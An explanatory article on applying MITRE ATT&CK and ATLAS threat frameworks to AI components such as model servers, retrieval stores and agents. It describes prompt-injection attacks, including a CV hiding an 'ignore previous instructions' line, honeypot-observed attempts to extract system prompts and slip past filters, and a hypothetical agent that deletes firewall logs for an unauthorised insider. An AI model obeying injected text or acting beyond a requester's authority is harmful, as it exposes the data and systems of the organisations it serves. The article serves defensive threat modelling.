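# Using Adversary-Tactic Frameworks to Assess AI Components in Enterprise Security

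## What is a tactic-based threat framework, and what counts as an AI component?

A tactic-based threat framework is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, sorted by what they are trying to achieve at each point of an attack. The best-known example is MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, started it in 2013 to describe attacks on Windows networks and has since extended it to cloud services, containers, mobile devices and industrial control systems. It gives people who investigate, simulate or defend against attacks one set of names for the same events. In a 2022 survey that MITRE (2026) cites, more than 80% of North American organisations rated ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy.

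Many organisations now run AI models alongside their databases and servers. Some only answer questions, while others read email, open support tickets or change records. Security teams at these organisations need a way to describe attacks on the models, and the vocabulary they already have is the obvious place to start.

### A cloud intrusion in ATT&CK's terms

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a *tactic* as the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials. It defines a *technique* as the method used to achieve that goal, and a *sub-technique* as a more specific form of the method. A *procedure* is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique in a recorded case.

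A real intrusion shows how tactics, techniques and procedures differ. Unit 42's *Bling Libra's Tactical Evolution*, a 2024 report by the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an extortion group attacked a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The group, which appears in ATT&CK as ShinyHunters, found an access key for the account in a file on the open internet and logged in with it. The tactic is Initial Access. The technique is Valid Accounts, the use of genuine credentials to get in. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) has four sub-techniques, for default, domain, local and cloud accounts, and the stolen AWS key falls under cloud accounts. The procedure is the group's specific method of taking access keys from public repositories and using them to enter a victim's AWS environment. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020), the entry for the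 cloud sub-technique, lists that procedure alongside those of twenty other groups, campaigns and pieces of software.

Once inside, the attackers needed to find out what the key let them access, a goal classified as the tactic Discovery. They asked AWS for a list of the account's users, which is an example of the sub-technique in MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2020). The request failed because the key had permissions only for S3, Amazon's file storage service. They then requested and received the names of the storage containers, or "buckets". Almost a month later they returned, opened the list of buckets in a file-transfer program and deleted some of them, which falls under the tactic Impact. They then sent an extortion email.

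ATT&CK divides data theft into two tactics, Collection (gathering the data) and Exfiltration (getting it out). MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) lists reading files in S3 as a Collection technique. Early versions of ATT&CK had no separate Collection tactic. MITRE split the two because they can happen at different times and a defender can detect them in different places, according to the framework's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). The AWS victim could detect neither because it had not switched on the logs that record access to individual files, so Unit 42 could not establish what data had left. The ransom note contained proof of access but few specifics, which makes the theft the least certain step in the reconstruction.

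The remaining term, *mitigation*, means a class of measure that prevents a technique from working or from having the effect the attacker wants. MITRE describes mitigations without naming products. For cloud accounts, they include multi-factor authentication, regular replacement of access keys and routine review of privileged accounts. For account discovery, MITRE recommends limiting who may list accounts. In the AWS case, narrow permissions kept the attackers from seeing the account's users, but the key they used had full rights within S3, including the right to delete.

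### How MITRE compiles the catalogue

MITRE builds ATT&CK from observed attacker behaviour. According to Strom and colleagues, most entries come from public incident reports, with further material from conference talks, malware samples and defenders' observations. MITRE also includes some techniques from offensive research when it judges that attackers are likely to adopt them. It does not try to list every conceivable attack on software.

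This policy keeps the catalogue realistic but incomplete. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. MITRE considers unpublished evidence that contributors supply, but a technique's absence from ATT&CK is still weak evidence that nobody uses it. That evidence is weakest for new technology, where the public record is short.

The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its Enterprise part, which covers business IT, cloud and containers, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations. The technique counts are not directly comparable, since MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly to reduce the number of techniques and to even out their level of detail.

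Tactics change more slowly, because attackers' goals do. Still, MITRE has revised them when the existing set left something out or grouped too much together. It added Impact in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks showed that a list of tactics aimed at stealing information was incomplete. The latest revision, included in the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Older reports, such as Unit 42's, therefore refer to 14 Enterprise tactics.

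### Reading the matrix

MITRE publishes the catalogue as a *matrix*, a table with one column for each tactic and the techniques listed beneath. The tactics are unordered, and an intrusion need not include all of them, but the table is easily mistaken for a timeline because Initial Access is towards the left and Impact is at the far right. MITRE contrasts its unordered tactics with the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into ordered phases.

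The AWS intrusion did not follow the matrix's order of tactics. Unit 42 reported no Persistence, the tactic of securing continued access, and no Lateral Movement to other systems. The attackers listed the buckets, went inactive, and listed them again a month later. Execution comes right after Initial Access in the matrix, but in this attack it came after the deletions, when the group ran a script that created new buckets with its own name in their titles. Unit 42 could see no purpose for this except mockery. The order of events in a particular attack is separate information, called an *attack path*, which is the series of techniques that leads from an entry point to harm.

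One technique can also appear in several columns. An attacker may use a stolen cloud account to get in, stay in or gain further privileges, and MITRE lists the technique under a tactic for each. One action can also count as different techniques, depending on its purpose. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an attacker who deletes files to avoid detection is using an evasion technique, while one who deletes them to deprive the owner of the data is using Data Destruction, under Impact. An analyst who assigns a tactic is therefore judging the attacker's purpose, which a log entry that reads "file deleted" may not be enough to establish.

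### What security teams do with it

Threat modelling means working out in advance how somebody could attack a system. A team selects the techniques that apply to its technology and arranges them into plausible attack paths. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this on a larger scale for attackers who use AI. They used ATT&CK to break nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimated the probability of success, which allowed them to compare the tactics. AI appeared to help attackers most with Execution, Impact and Initial Access. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures because the estimates are rough, but the comparison would have been hard to make without a common list of steps.

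In detection planning, a team identifies the *telemetry*, meaning logs and other records, that would reveal each technique. Attackers run the Windows command ipconfig to learn about a network, but administrators also run it routinely. Strom and colleagues suggest that a searchable record of its use may be enough, since an alert every time would overwhelm analysts.

MITRE created ATT&CK for attack emulation, in which testers repeat the known behaviour of real attackers to see whether the defences respond. MITRE ran exercises on a monitored part of its own corporate network, with one team imitating attackers and another trying to detect them. Both teams needed a shared list of behaviours to plan the exercises and measure progress.

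Teams also use the framework to choose controls. Each technique entry links to mitigations, and other organisations' lists of security measures can be mapped to the same techniques. *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, includes such a mapping for the CIS Safeguards, a standard set of protective measures. After the AWS intrusion, Unit 42 also recommended a specific control, requiring multi-factor authentication before anyone can delete a bucket.

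MITRE's *Get Started* divides the uses slightly differently. It treats threat intelligence, the study of particular attackers, as a separate use and puts the choice of tools and logging under "assessment and engineering".

### The AI components of an enterprise

An AI component is any part of an enterprise system that runs, feeds, stores or acts for an AI model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) covers systems from older machine-learning programs that flag anomalies to language models that read email, browse the web and operate other software. A company's internal IT assistant, which answers employees' questions and can open support tickets, contains most of the important parts.

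The central component is the *model*, a large set of numerical parameters, fixed by training, that a computer uses to turn input into output. Employees' questions reach it through an *inference endpoint*, the network address at which the model accepts input and returns a result. Before sending a question there, the application adds a *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions ("answer only questions about company IT"). It may also search a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents such as manuals and old tickets, and add the passages that seem relevant. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model receives the instructions, the passages and the question together as one long text.

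An assistant that can open tickets is also an *agent*, a model that takes actions by calling tools. A *tool* is a function or outside service such as email, search or a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. This may repeat many times before the task is finished. The agent often works under a *machine identity*, an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. *Agent memory* holds information from one step or session that can become part of the model's input in a later one.

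Two more components are used before any employee asks a question. The *training pipeline* consists of the data, code and machines that produce a model or adapt it to a company's needs. The *model registry* stores finished versions until somebody deploys them. A company that rents its model from a provider may operate neither, though it still depends on the provider's.

ATLAS, MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, already covers several of these parts. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists retrieval databases and agent tools as sources from which an attacker can take data. It also lists entries for discovering an agent's configuration, including its tool definitions and the triggers that activate it. An attacker can look up which tools an agent can call, much as they would list the buckets in an AWS account.

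### Prompt injection

Language models are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. Security teams will not know this weakness from their databases. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system as a user, which is the case covered in an early description by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It is indirect when the text is inside content that the model reads, and then the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by the NCSC's David C, gives the example of a recruitment tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may treat that line as a command.

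SQL injection is a similar problem, in which someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and only predicts the next token. Developers can label outside content or train a model to give priority to the real instructions. David C considers these measures useful because they make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that is not built into the technology. Blocking known phrases is less effective, because an attacker can reword the request. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the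 way SQL injection is. This argument is based on how current models work. Only testing can establish how often an attack succeeds against a particular product.

The harm an attacker can do through a model depends on what the model is connected to. David C's rule is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The worst outcome may be a misleading answer if the model only drafts text, but it could be a serious breach if an agent has access to email and a customer database.

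Suppose somebody sends the IT assistant a support ticket with a hidden instruction to look up customer records and email them to an outside address. Like the group with the AWS key, this attacker wants to get valuable data out. But the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent uses its own, and the decisive step is a sentence in the ticket. MITRE has responded with ATLAS and by adding AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has begun to emulate prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. These efforts all assume that attacks on AI can be sorted by the attacker's goal, as attacks on cloud accounts are. Can one vocabulary of attacker goals describe a system's accounts, storage, models and agents well enough for a team to assess them together?

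## How much of an AI component do cloud, container, API and identity threat models already cover?

MITRE has had to decide several times whether ATT&CK's existing tactics still describe what attackers want when they target a new technology, or whether that technology needs its own catalogue. Cloud services and containers raised this question, as AI does now. The earlier decisions bear directly on AI because most of an AI deployment consists of containers, APIs, accounts and databases that security teams already assess.

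### Earlier extensions of the tactic model

MITRE added cloud computing to ATT&CK in October 2019. Most of the people it consulted regarded the cloud as an extension of the company network, so MITRE put the new material in the Enterprise part of ATT&CK instead of building a separate model. It used *platform labels* to show which kinds of system each technique works on, so a team can filter the matrix to see only the techniques for its own technology. The release added or updated 36 techniques, with labels for the three largest cloud providers, two Microsoft products, and software as a service (SaaS), which covers applications that a provider hosts and customers use over the internet.

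The tactics needed little change. MITRE widened Lateral Movement because an attacker in the cloud can use a stolen browser cookie or access token to move from one web application to another without accessing a second machine. Finding evidence was harder because few companies had published reports of cloud incidents. MITRE took almost all its technique ideas from outside contributors, which makes the early cloud entries harder for an outsider to check than those based on published intrusions.

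The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Cloud* project merged the provider labels into infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers and storage. In October 2024 MITRE replaced the labels that still carried product names, such as Azure AD and Google Workspace, with Identity Provider and Office Suite. An identity provider is a service, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, that manages accounts and sign-on for many applications. As of mid-2026, MITRE listed techniques against identity providers under nine tactics. Credential Access had the most, with eight, while Collection, Exfiltration and Impact had none, presumably because attackers go through an identity provider to reach something else.

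A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs, isolated from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes is widely used software that runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. When Microsoft's cloud security team began to list attacks on Kubernetes, it found that the techniques differed from those used against Windows or Linux but the tactics were similar. Microsoft's *Threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2020) therefore kept nine ATT&CK tactics and listed new techniques under them. For example, "initial access to the computer" became "initial access to the cluster", and its techniques included putting a compromised container image in a company's private registry.

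About a year later, MITRE added containers to ATT&CK, drawing on Microsoft's matrix. *The evolution of a matrix* (Ante and Bajzek, 2021) describes two rules that shaped the result. MITRE reused an existing technique wherever one fitted, so Microsoft's "Exposed sensitive interfaces" became External Remote Services, which ATT&CK already had for remote access to company networks. MITRE also included only techniques that had been used in real attacks. This excluded the poisoning of CoreDNS, the service that translates names into addresses inside a cluster, because only researchers had demonstrated it.

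Reusing techniques lets analysts describe an attack path in the same terms when it crosses from a container into a cloud account, but it loses detail. Microsoft's matrix has an entry for the Kubelet API, an interface on each machine in a cluster, with a note that anyone who can reach its read-only port can list the running containers without a password. In ATT&CK this entry became Network Service Scanning, a name that could apply to almost any network.

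Microsoft kept its own matrix, which still includes CoreDNS poisoning. Keeping a separate matrix means mapping its techniques to ATT&CK's. Microsoft's *Mitigate threats with the new threat matrix for Kubernetes* (2022) added these links, some of them by analogy. For example, it linked "Backdoor container", in which attackers use Kubernetes to keep their code running after a restart, to an ATT&CK technique in which operating-system services do the same job. Some techniques had no counterpart to link to. The two matrices also diverge over time. The online version of Microsoft's *Threat Matrix for Kubernetes* has a single column for Defense Evasion, the tactic that MITRE split in two in April 2026.

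The best-known list for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, ranks weaknesses and contains no tactics. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published this list, the API Security Top 10, in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The top entry is broken object-level authorisation, in which a server checks that a caller has logged in but not that the requested record belongs to them. Lower entries include unrestricted resource consumption and unsafe consumption of APIs, which means trusting data from another company's service more than data from a user.

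Developers can use a list of weaknesses to decide what to fix before anybody attacks, and the list doesn't depend on incident reports. But it doesn't cover the attacker's purpose. Somebody who exploits broken object-level authorisation might be looking around, copying customer records or deleting them, which ATT&CK would classify as Discovery, Collection and Impact respectively. A team that wants to place the weakness in an attack path has to choose the tactic itself. It also has to work out what an attack would look like in its logs, because the list describes missing checks rather than attacker behaviour.

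### An AI deployment, layer by layer

Four layers of the internal IT assistant have conventional counterparts. Techniques that MITRE wrote for those counterparts apply unchanged to each layer.

| AI component | Conventional counterpart | ATT&CK techniques that apply | First question they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Container | Deploy Container; Escape to Host; Resource Hijacking | Does the model inside behave as its owner intends? |
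| Inference endpoint | API | Exploit Public-Facing Application; External Remote Services; Cloud Service Hijacking | Is a valid request an attempt to manipulate the model? |
| Agent | Machine identity | Valid Accounts (cloud accounts); Steal Application Access Token; Application Access Token | Whose instruction was the agent following? |
| Retrieval store | Cloud database | Data from Information Repositories (databases); Data from Cloud Storage | Will the model treat a stored passage as an instruction? |

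A model server is the program that loads a model and runs it. To an attacker who wants computing power, it is like any other container. MITRE's *Deploy Container* (2021) mentions that attackers can start containers through Kubeflow, a toolkit for machine learning on Kubernetes. MITRE suggests looking for containers that come from an unapproved image, run with unusual privileges or were started by someone who is not an administrator, and this detection works the same way whether or not a model is present. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) covers breaking out of a container onto the machine that runs it, where the attacker can reach the other containers. TeamTNT, a group recorded using both techniques, also installed cryptocurrency miners in Kubernetes clusters, which falls under MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2019).

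These techniques barely cover the model itself. MITRE recommends scanning container images before deployment, which may find malware or an outdated library, but scanning the model's parameters won't show how the model will respond to a particular question. ATT&CK includes techniques for tampering with software on its way to the customer, so a team can record that somebody replaced the model file, but that record doesn't describe how the replacement changes the assistant's answers.

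Three familiar problems at the inference endpoint are an interface the owner never meant to expose, a bug in the software behind it, and theft of service. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the entry for the sub-technique Cloud Service Hijacking, includes "LLMjacking", in which attackers run queries on a victim's cloud-hosted model at the victim's expense. MITRE considers this hard to prevent because it abuses a normal feature of the service, and suggests watching for heavy use from unauthorised regions or by accounts that are behaving oddly. These checks concern who is calling and how much they use, so they can miss a prompt injection that an authorised employee sends in the right format and at a normal rate. Only the wording of such a request distinguishes it from an ordinary question.

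An agent's credentials are like those of any other software. MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token* applies to containers, IaaS, identity providers, office suites and SaaS, which together cover most places where a company would run an agent. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* covers attackers who then present a stolen token instead of a password. The token bypasses the second authentication factor and may still work after the user changes their password. MITRE adds that this access can be hard to detect, even for the service provider, because it can look like a legitimate workflow.

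An agent may be misused through a legitimate workflow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five allied agencies co-wrote, gives a hypothetical but plausible example. A company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. An analyst could correctly record the deletion under ATT&CK's technique for deleting logs, but nobody stole a token, and the account in the audit trail is the agent's. To find the insider, the analyst would need a record that connects the deletion to the request, and identity logs don't normally contain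 one.

The retrieval store is the layer a data-protection team will recognise most easily. MITRE's database entry, *Data from Information Repositories* (2025), covers attackers who collect personal or financial data from services such as PostgreSQL and Snowflake. Related MITRE entries include SharePoint, Confluence, messaging applications and customer-management software. Companies commonly fill retrieval stores from these sources, so a team may already monitor the original data but not the copy.

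These are all Collection techniques, which cover what an attacker takes out, but what somebody puts into a retrieval store also matters. ATT&CK's Data Manipulation technique covers altered records, but it falls under Impact, where the false record is itself the harm. A poisoned passage is an early step in an attack. It has no effect until an employee asks a related question, the application retrieves the passage and the model acts on it, possibly weeks later and with that employee's data in its context. The nearest idea in the older lists is probably OWASP's warning about unsafe consumption of APIs, which treats incoming data from a trusted partner as a danger but gives no guidance for a component that can't separate data from commands.

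Platform labels can hide some of this inherited coverage. MITRE labels Cloud Service Hijacking for SaaS only, and the database entry for IaaS, SaaS and the main operating systems but not for containers. The Containers view that MITRE published in mid-2026 had ten tactics, which did not include Collection or Exfiltration. A team that runs its own retrieval store in a container and filters ATT&CK by the Containers label alone will see no technique for stealing the contents. It needs to select every label that fits the component, including the underlying operating system. ATLAS also has platform labels, so the team needs to do the same there.

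### What attackers do to exposed model servers

The layer-by-layer comparison shows which attacks are possible. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) provides some evidence of which ones happen, using decoy model servers that recorded the traffic they received. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular free program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a login by default, and people often leave it open to the internet, perhaps by accident. The paper cites an earlier measurement that found 152,137 such endpoints over 362 days.

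Such a decoy is called a *honeypot*. It has no legitimate users, so every visit is at least suspicious. This one accepted the same requests as Ollama and returned believable replies after realistic delays, but it had no model behind it. Elzer and colleagues built a simple version with fixed replies and a more elaborate one that kept track of each visitor's earlier requests and could repeat a phrase or do basic arithmetic. They ran each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and on a university network. Over the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four deployments recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

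Most of this was reconnaissance. About 79% of the requests were queries for the available models, the running models or the server's Ollama version. Another 19% sent input to a model, and over half of those were arithmetic questions such as 7 times 8. Elzer and colleagues think such trivial prompts tested whether the server worked and which model it was running. The remaining 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. Nearly all of these were downloads, and they came from only 45 addresses.

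The infrastructure attacks would look familiar to anyone who defends web servers. Some attackers entered a file path in place of a model name to try to read cloud credentials or private keys. Others gave the internal address from which a cloud server can fetch its own temporary credentials. ATT&CK has had a sub-technique for this for years. At least one attacker tried to start cryptocurrency mining through the function that creates models.

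A smaller group of requests made sense only against an AI system. Visitors asked for the system prompt or for previous users' conversations, sometimes in French or another language to get past filters. Elzer and colleagues also saw attempts to have the model use tools, including some that read and write files. In 27 requests, the sender tried to create a model with built-in text that claimed to have found a security flaw and asked for a donation in Bitcoin. Another 29 gave a new model the name of a well-known one, which might have deceived users into talking to an altered version. These cases show why the first question in the table matters, because the container and server software would have been unchanged and the attacker would have used a documented function that required no password.

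The percentages are a poor guide to risk because they count requests, and a few addresses sent a very large number of them. One address sent 63,690 to a single decoy, while the median visitor sent two or three. Some of the traffic came from search engines and researchers who scan the whole internet. The sample is also limited to visitors looking for open Ollama servers. An assistant behind a company's login page will be reached by fewer scanners and more people who already have an account.

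The decoy's lack of a model limits the study more, because the decoy could show that somebody tried a prompt injection but not whether it would have worked or what the attacker would have done with the result. The decoy also had no real tools, credentials or neighbouring systems, so Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement were practically impossible, and Elzer and colleagues saw neither. They saw no indirect prompt injection either, but this doesn't show that it is rare, because the decoy never read a document, email or web page that an attacker could have planted. Some visitors may also have noticed the imitation. More than 1,500 prompts asked the decoy to reverse a random string of letters, a task that even the elaborate version had no rule for. A careful attacker could have used that as a test and left before trying anything interesting.

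Elzer and colleagues sorted the activity they saw by ATLAS tactic and found examples of 14 of the 16. The behaviour was less varied than that count suggests, because they listed some of it under more than one tactic. Use of the open, unprotected interface appears under both Initial Access and AI Model Access, which is not an ATT&CK tactic, and file-path tricks appear under three tactics. Most of the infrastructure attacks would have fitted ATT&CK just as well.

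### The allied agencies' position

How an organisation should divide the work between old and new frameworks is partly a matter of policy, and six government agencies have taken a position on it in their guidance on agents, the source of the patching example. They are the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and two US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

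The agencies want organisations to handle AI security, including the security of agents, within their established cyber security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems, so proven principles such as least privilege, continuous monitoring and layered defences should still apply. The agencies use "frameworks" to mean an organisation's whole way of managing security, not only a catalogue like ATT&CK, so a company could follow the advice and still need a second catalogue for its models.

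An appendix to the guidance lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent, including threat modelling with ATT&CK. For deploying the agent, the agencies recommend more specialised lists, including ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) make a similar division in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They call traditional security models essential but say these models miss some attack paths that AI introduces.

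The case for keeping AI inside the existing programme is strongest for identity and permissions. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and short-lived credentials, and checking its authorisation at each request instead of once at start-up. An identity team can do this with tools it already has. In the patching example, checking whether the person making the request was allowed to delete logs would have stopped the deletion, however the prompt was worded. A separate AI security team might well have focused on the prompt's wording and left the excessive permissions in place.

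The argument is weaker where the risk lies between components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component connected to it. The agent keeps using permissions it received at start-up, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Each flaw is ordinary, and a review of the scheduling component alone might rate it as low risk. The agencies conclude that examining components one at a time is insufficient for agents, and they recommend safety-engineering methods that analyse the whole system. That criticism applies to any table with one row per layer. The guidance relies on reasoning and invented scenarios rather than measurements, so it can't show how often such combinations cause real incidents.

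The agencies also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. For ATLAS, this warning was already somewhat out of date in May 2026, because MITRE had added entries on agents' tools and configuration the year before.

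## How is the MITRE ATLAS framework for AI built, and which tactics does it share?

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, with tactics as columns, techniques and sub-techniques beneath them, and mitigations linked to the techniques. MITRE links 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics to an ATT&CK tactic, and 13 of those pairs share a name. A team could therefore merge the two matrices column by column and get a usable result for most columns. But MITRE wrote many of the ATLAS definitions specifically for AI systems, so two columns with the same name can cover different behaviour. The two frameworks also change at very different speeds.

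### From a 2020 matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of October 2020. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021. The release note from MITRE (2021) lists 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics came from version 9 of ATT&CK.

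ATLAS again has 16 tactics, after a period with fewer. MITRE publishes the catalogue as a structured text file, and the July 2026 release, *ATLAS* (2026), includes a creation date for every tactic. The two tactics that exist only in ATLAS date from May 2021, ten others from January 2022, and the remaining four from October 2023 or later. In September 2025 MITRE counted 15. MITRE seems to have dropped some of the imported tactics early on and restored them once it had techniques against AI to put in them. Lateral Movement came last, in October 2025.

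Many of the early techniques targeted models that classify or predict, for example by altering a picture to trick an image classifier. In November 2023, MITRE (2023) announced additions, made with Microsoft, for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The entries for prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (prompts or modifications that make a model ignore its safety restrictions) date from a few days earlier. In September 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 15 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents. These include planting instructions in an agent's memory, reading credentials from its configuration and using its tools to send data out.

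Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a project the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 so that its member organisations could help extend ATLAS. The project's first release, described in MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024), added new case studies and a way to report AI incidents. Cunningham and Dotter credit the phase that ended in April 2026 with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quicker analysis format for major AI incidents.

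| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* quotes the November figures from MITRE's changelog. ATLAS grew from 112 techniques and sub-techniques to 178 in the ten months to July 2026, an increase of nearly 60%. ATT&CK's Enterprise part had 691 in MITRE's October 2025 release and 706 a year later, an increase of about 2%. An assessment based on ATLAS therefore goes out of date much sooner than one based on ATT&CK.

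The count overstates how many new attacks have appeared, because MITRE also splits existing entries into narrower ones. In July 2026 it added one technique and seven sub-techniques. Three of those sub-techniques divide AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool that an agent uses, by whether the attacker alters the tool's description, its code or the replies it returns. The distinction still helps defenders, because a code review could find a malicious function but would miss a misleading reply from a service hosted elsewhere.

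Some published figures for ATLAS are out of date. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a March comparison of security frameworks, lists 14 ATLAS tactics and uses the outdated name "ML Attack Staging" for one of them. Of the catalogues it reviews, it still rates ATLAS the most comprehensive on attacks against models and their supply chain. The July file is not the latest release either. *SoK* (2026), an October survey of prompt injection, includes ATLAS entries that are missing from that file, such as one for communication between autonomous agents. Without the release number next to every ATLAS result, a team won't be able to tell later whether a gap was in its defences or in the catalogue.

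### The link to ATT&CK

Each technique in the file has an identifier, a description, dates, one or more tactics, one or more platform labels and a maturity label. Some also link to an ATT&CK counterpart. For example, the ATLAS entry for Valid Accounts, the technique behind the stolen AWS key, has the identifier AML.T0012, the platform label "Enterprise" and the maturity label "realized", and it links to ATT&CK's version, T1078. The ATLAS description is narrower, since it concerns passwords and API keys that give access to AI resources.

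Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, 37 link to an ATT&CK entry (28 techniques and 9 sub-techniques). Some link to the same entry, so the 37 links cover 33 different entries, under 5% of ATT&CK's Enterprise catalogue. ATLAS leaves out most of the conventional techniques that an attacker could use against the servers and accounts around a model, so a team that assessed its AI components with ATLAS alone would miss them.

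An ATLAS technique without a link to ATT&CK isn't necessarily new to AI. User Execution and Stage Capabilities have no link, although ATT&CK has techniques with the same names. Some of the links that do exist are loose or wrong. MITRE links AI Service Proxies, which covers services that resell access to AI models, to ATT&CK's entry for serverless cloud infrastructure. It also gives Exploitation for Credential Access the same ATT&CK identifier as Exploitation for Defense Evasion, even though ATT&CK has a separate entry for the first. A script that imports the links will copy these errors, though they are easy to correct by hand.

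Even when ATLAS correctly links a technique to one in ATT&CK, the two can differ in scope. In ATT&CK, Drive-by Compromise means that a website attacks a visitor's browser. The ATLAS entry also covers an agent that fetches a web page for a user and finds a prompt injection on it. Browser protection on employees' laptops might work well against the browser attack but do nothing about the prompt injection. Similarly, the ATLAS example of Escape to Host is an attacker who changes an agent's settings so that its tools run on the host machine instead of in the sandbox, and the container itself may have no flaw. A team that has a detection for an ATT&CK technique should therefore read both descriptions before marking the linked ATLAS technique as covered.

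### Platform and maturity labels

ATLAS has four platform labels. Predictive AI covers models that classify or forecast, such as a malware detector, generative AI covers models that produce content, and agentic AI covers agents. The fourth label, Enterprise, marks techniques that concern conventional IT, and 36 of the 37 entries with an ATT&CK link have this label. In ATT&CK, Enterprise is instead the name of the whole catalogue for business systems.

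An entry can have several labels. Agentic AI appears on 119 of the 178 entries, generative AI on 92, predictive AI on 70 and Enterprise on 61. For the internal IT assistant, a team would need to select agentic AI, generative AI and Enterprise. Selecting only agentic AI would leave out Valid Accounts and Unsecured Credentials, which have only the Enterprise label. It would also leave out Drive-by Compromise, even though that entry describes an attack on an agent.

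The labels contain errors too. Web Session Cookie covers attackers who use a stolen browser cookie to open someone else's chat history or agent control panel. MITRE labels it only for predictive AI, so even the team with three labels selected would not see it. Searching the unfiltered list for the names of one's own components is a quick and sensible check.

Maturity describes the evidence behind a technique. MITRE introduced the label in September 2025 with three levels:

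- *Feasible* means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, a simulated attack by testers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system.

MITRE labels 18 entries in the July file as feasible, 92 as demonstrated and 68 as realized, so more than 60% of ATLAS has no recorded use by a real attacker. ATT&CK's entries, by contrast, come mostly from observed intrusions. A team that combines the two catalogues without considering MITRE's maturity labels will mix techniques that criminals use with some that have only worked in a laboratory.

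The wider policy of ATLAS is reasonable for a young technology, because a defender who waited for incidents would prepare too late. A team with little time could use the label to start with the realized techniques, while a team designing a new agent would probably want the demonstrated techniques as well.

Filtering by maturity needs some care, because a technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. LLM Prompt Injection and its direct form are labeled realized, while its indirect form is labeled only demonstrated. A team that keeps only realized entries would lose the indirect form, which covers a malicious support ticket reaching the IT assistant and is the more worrying case for many companies.

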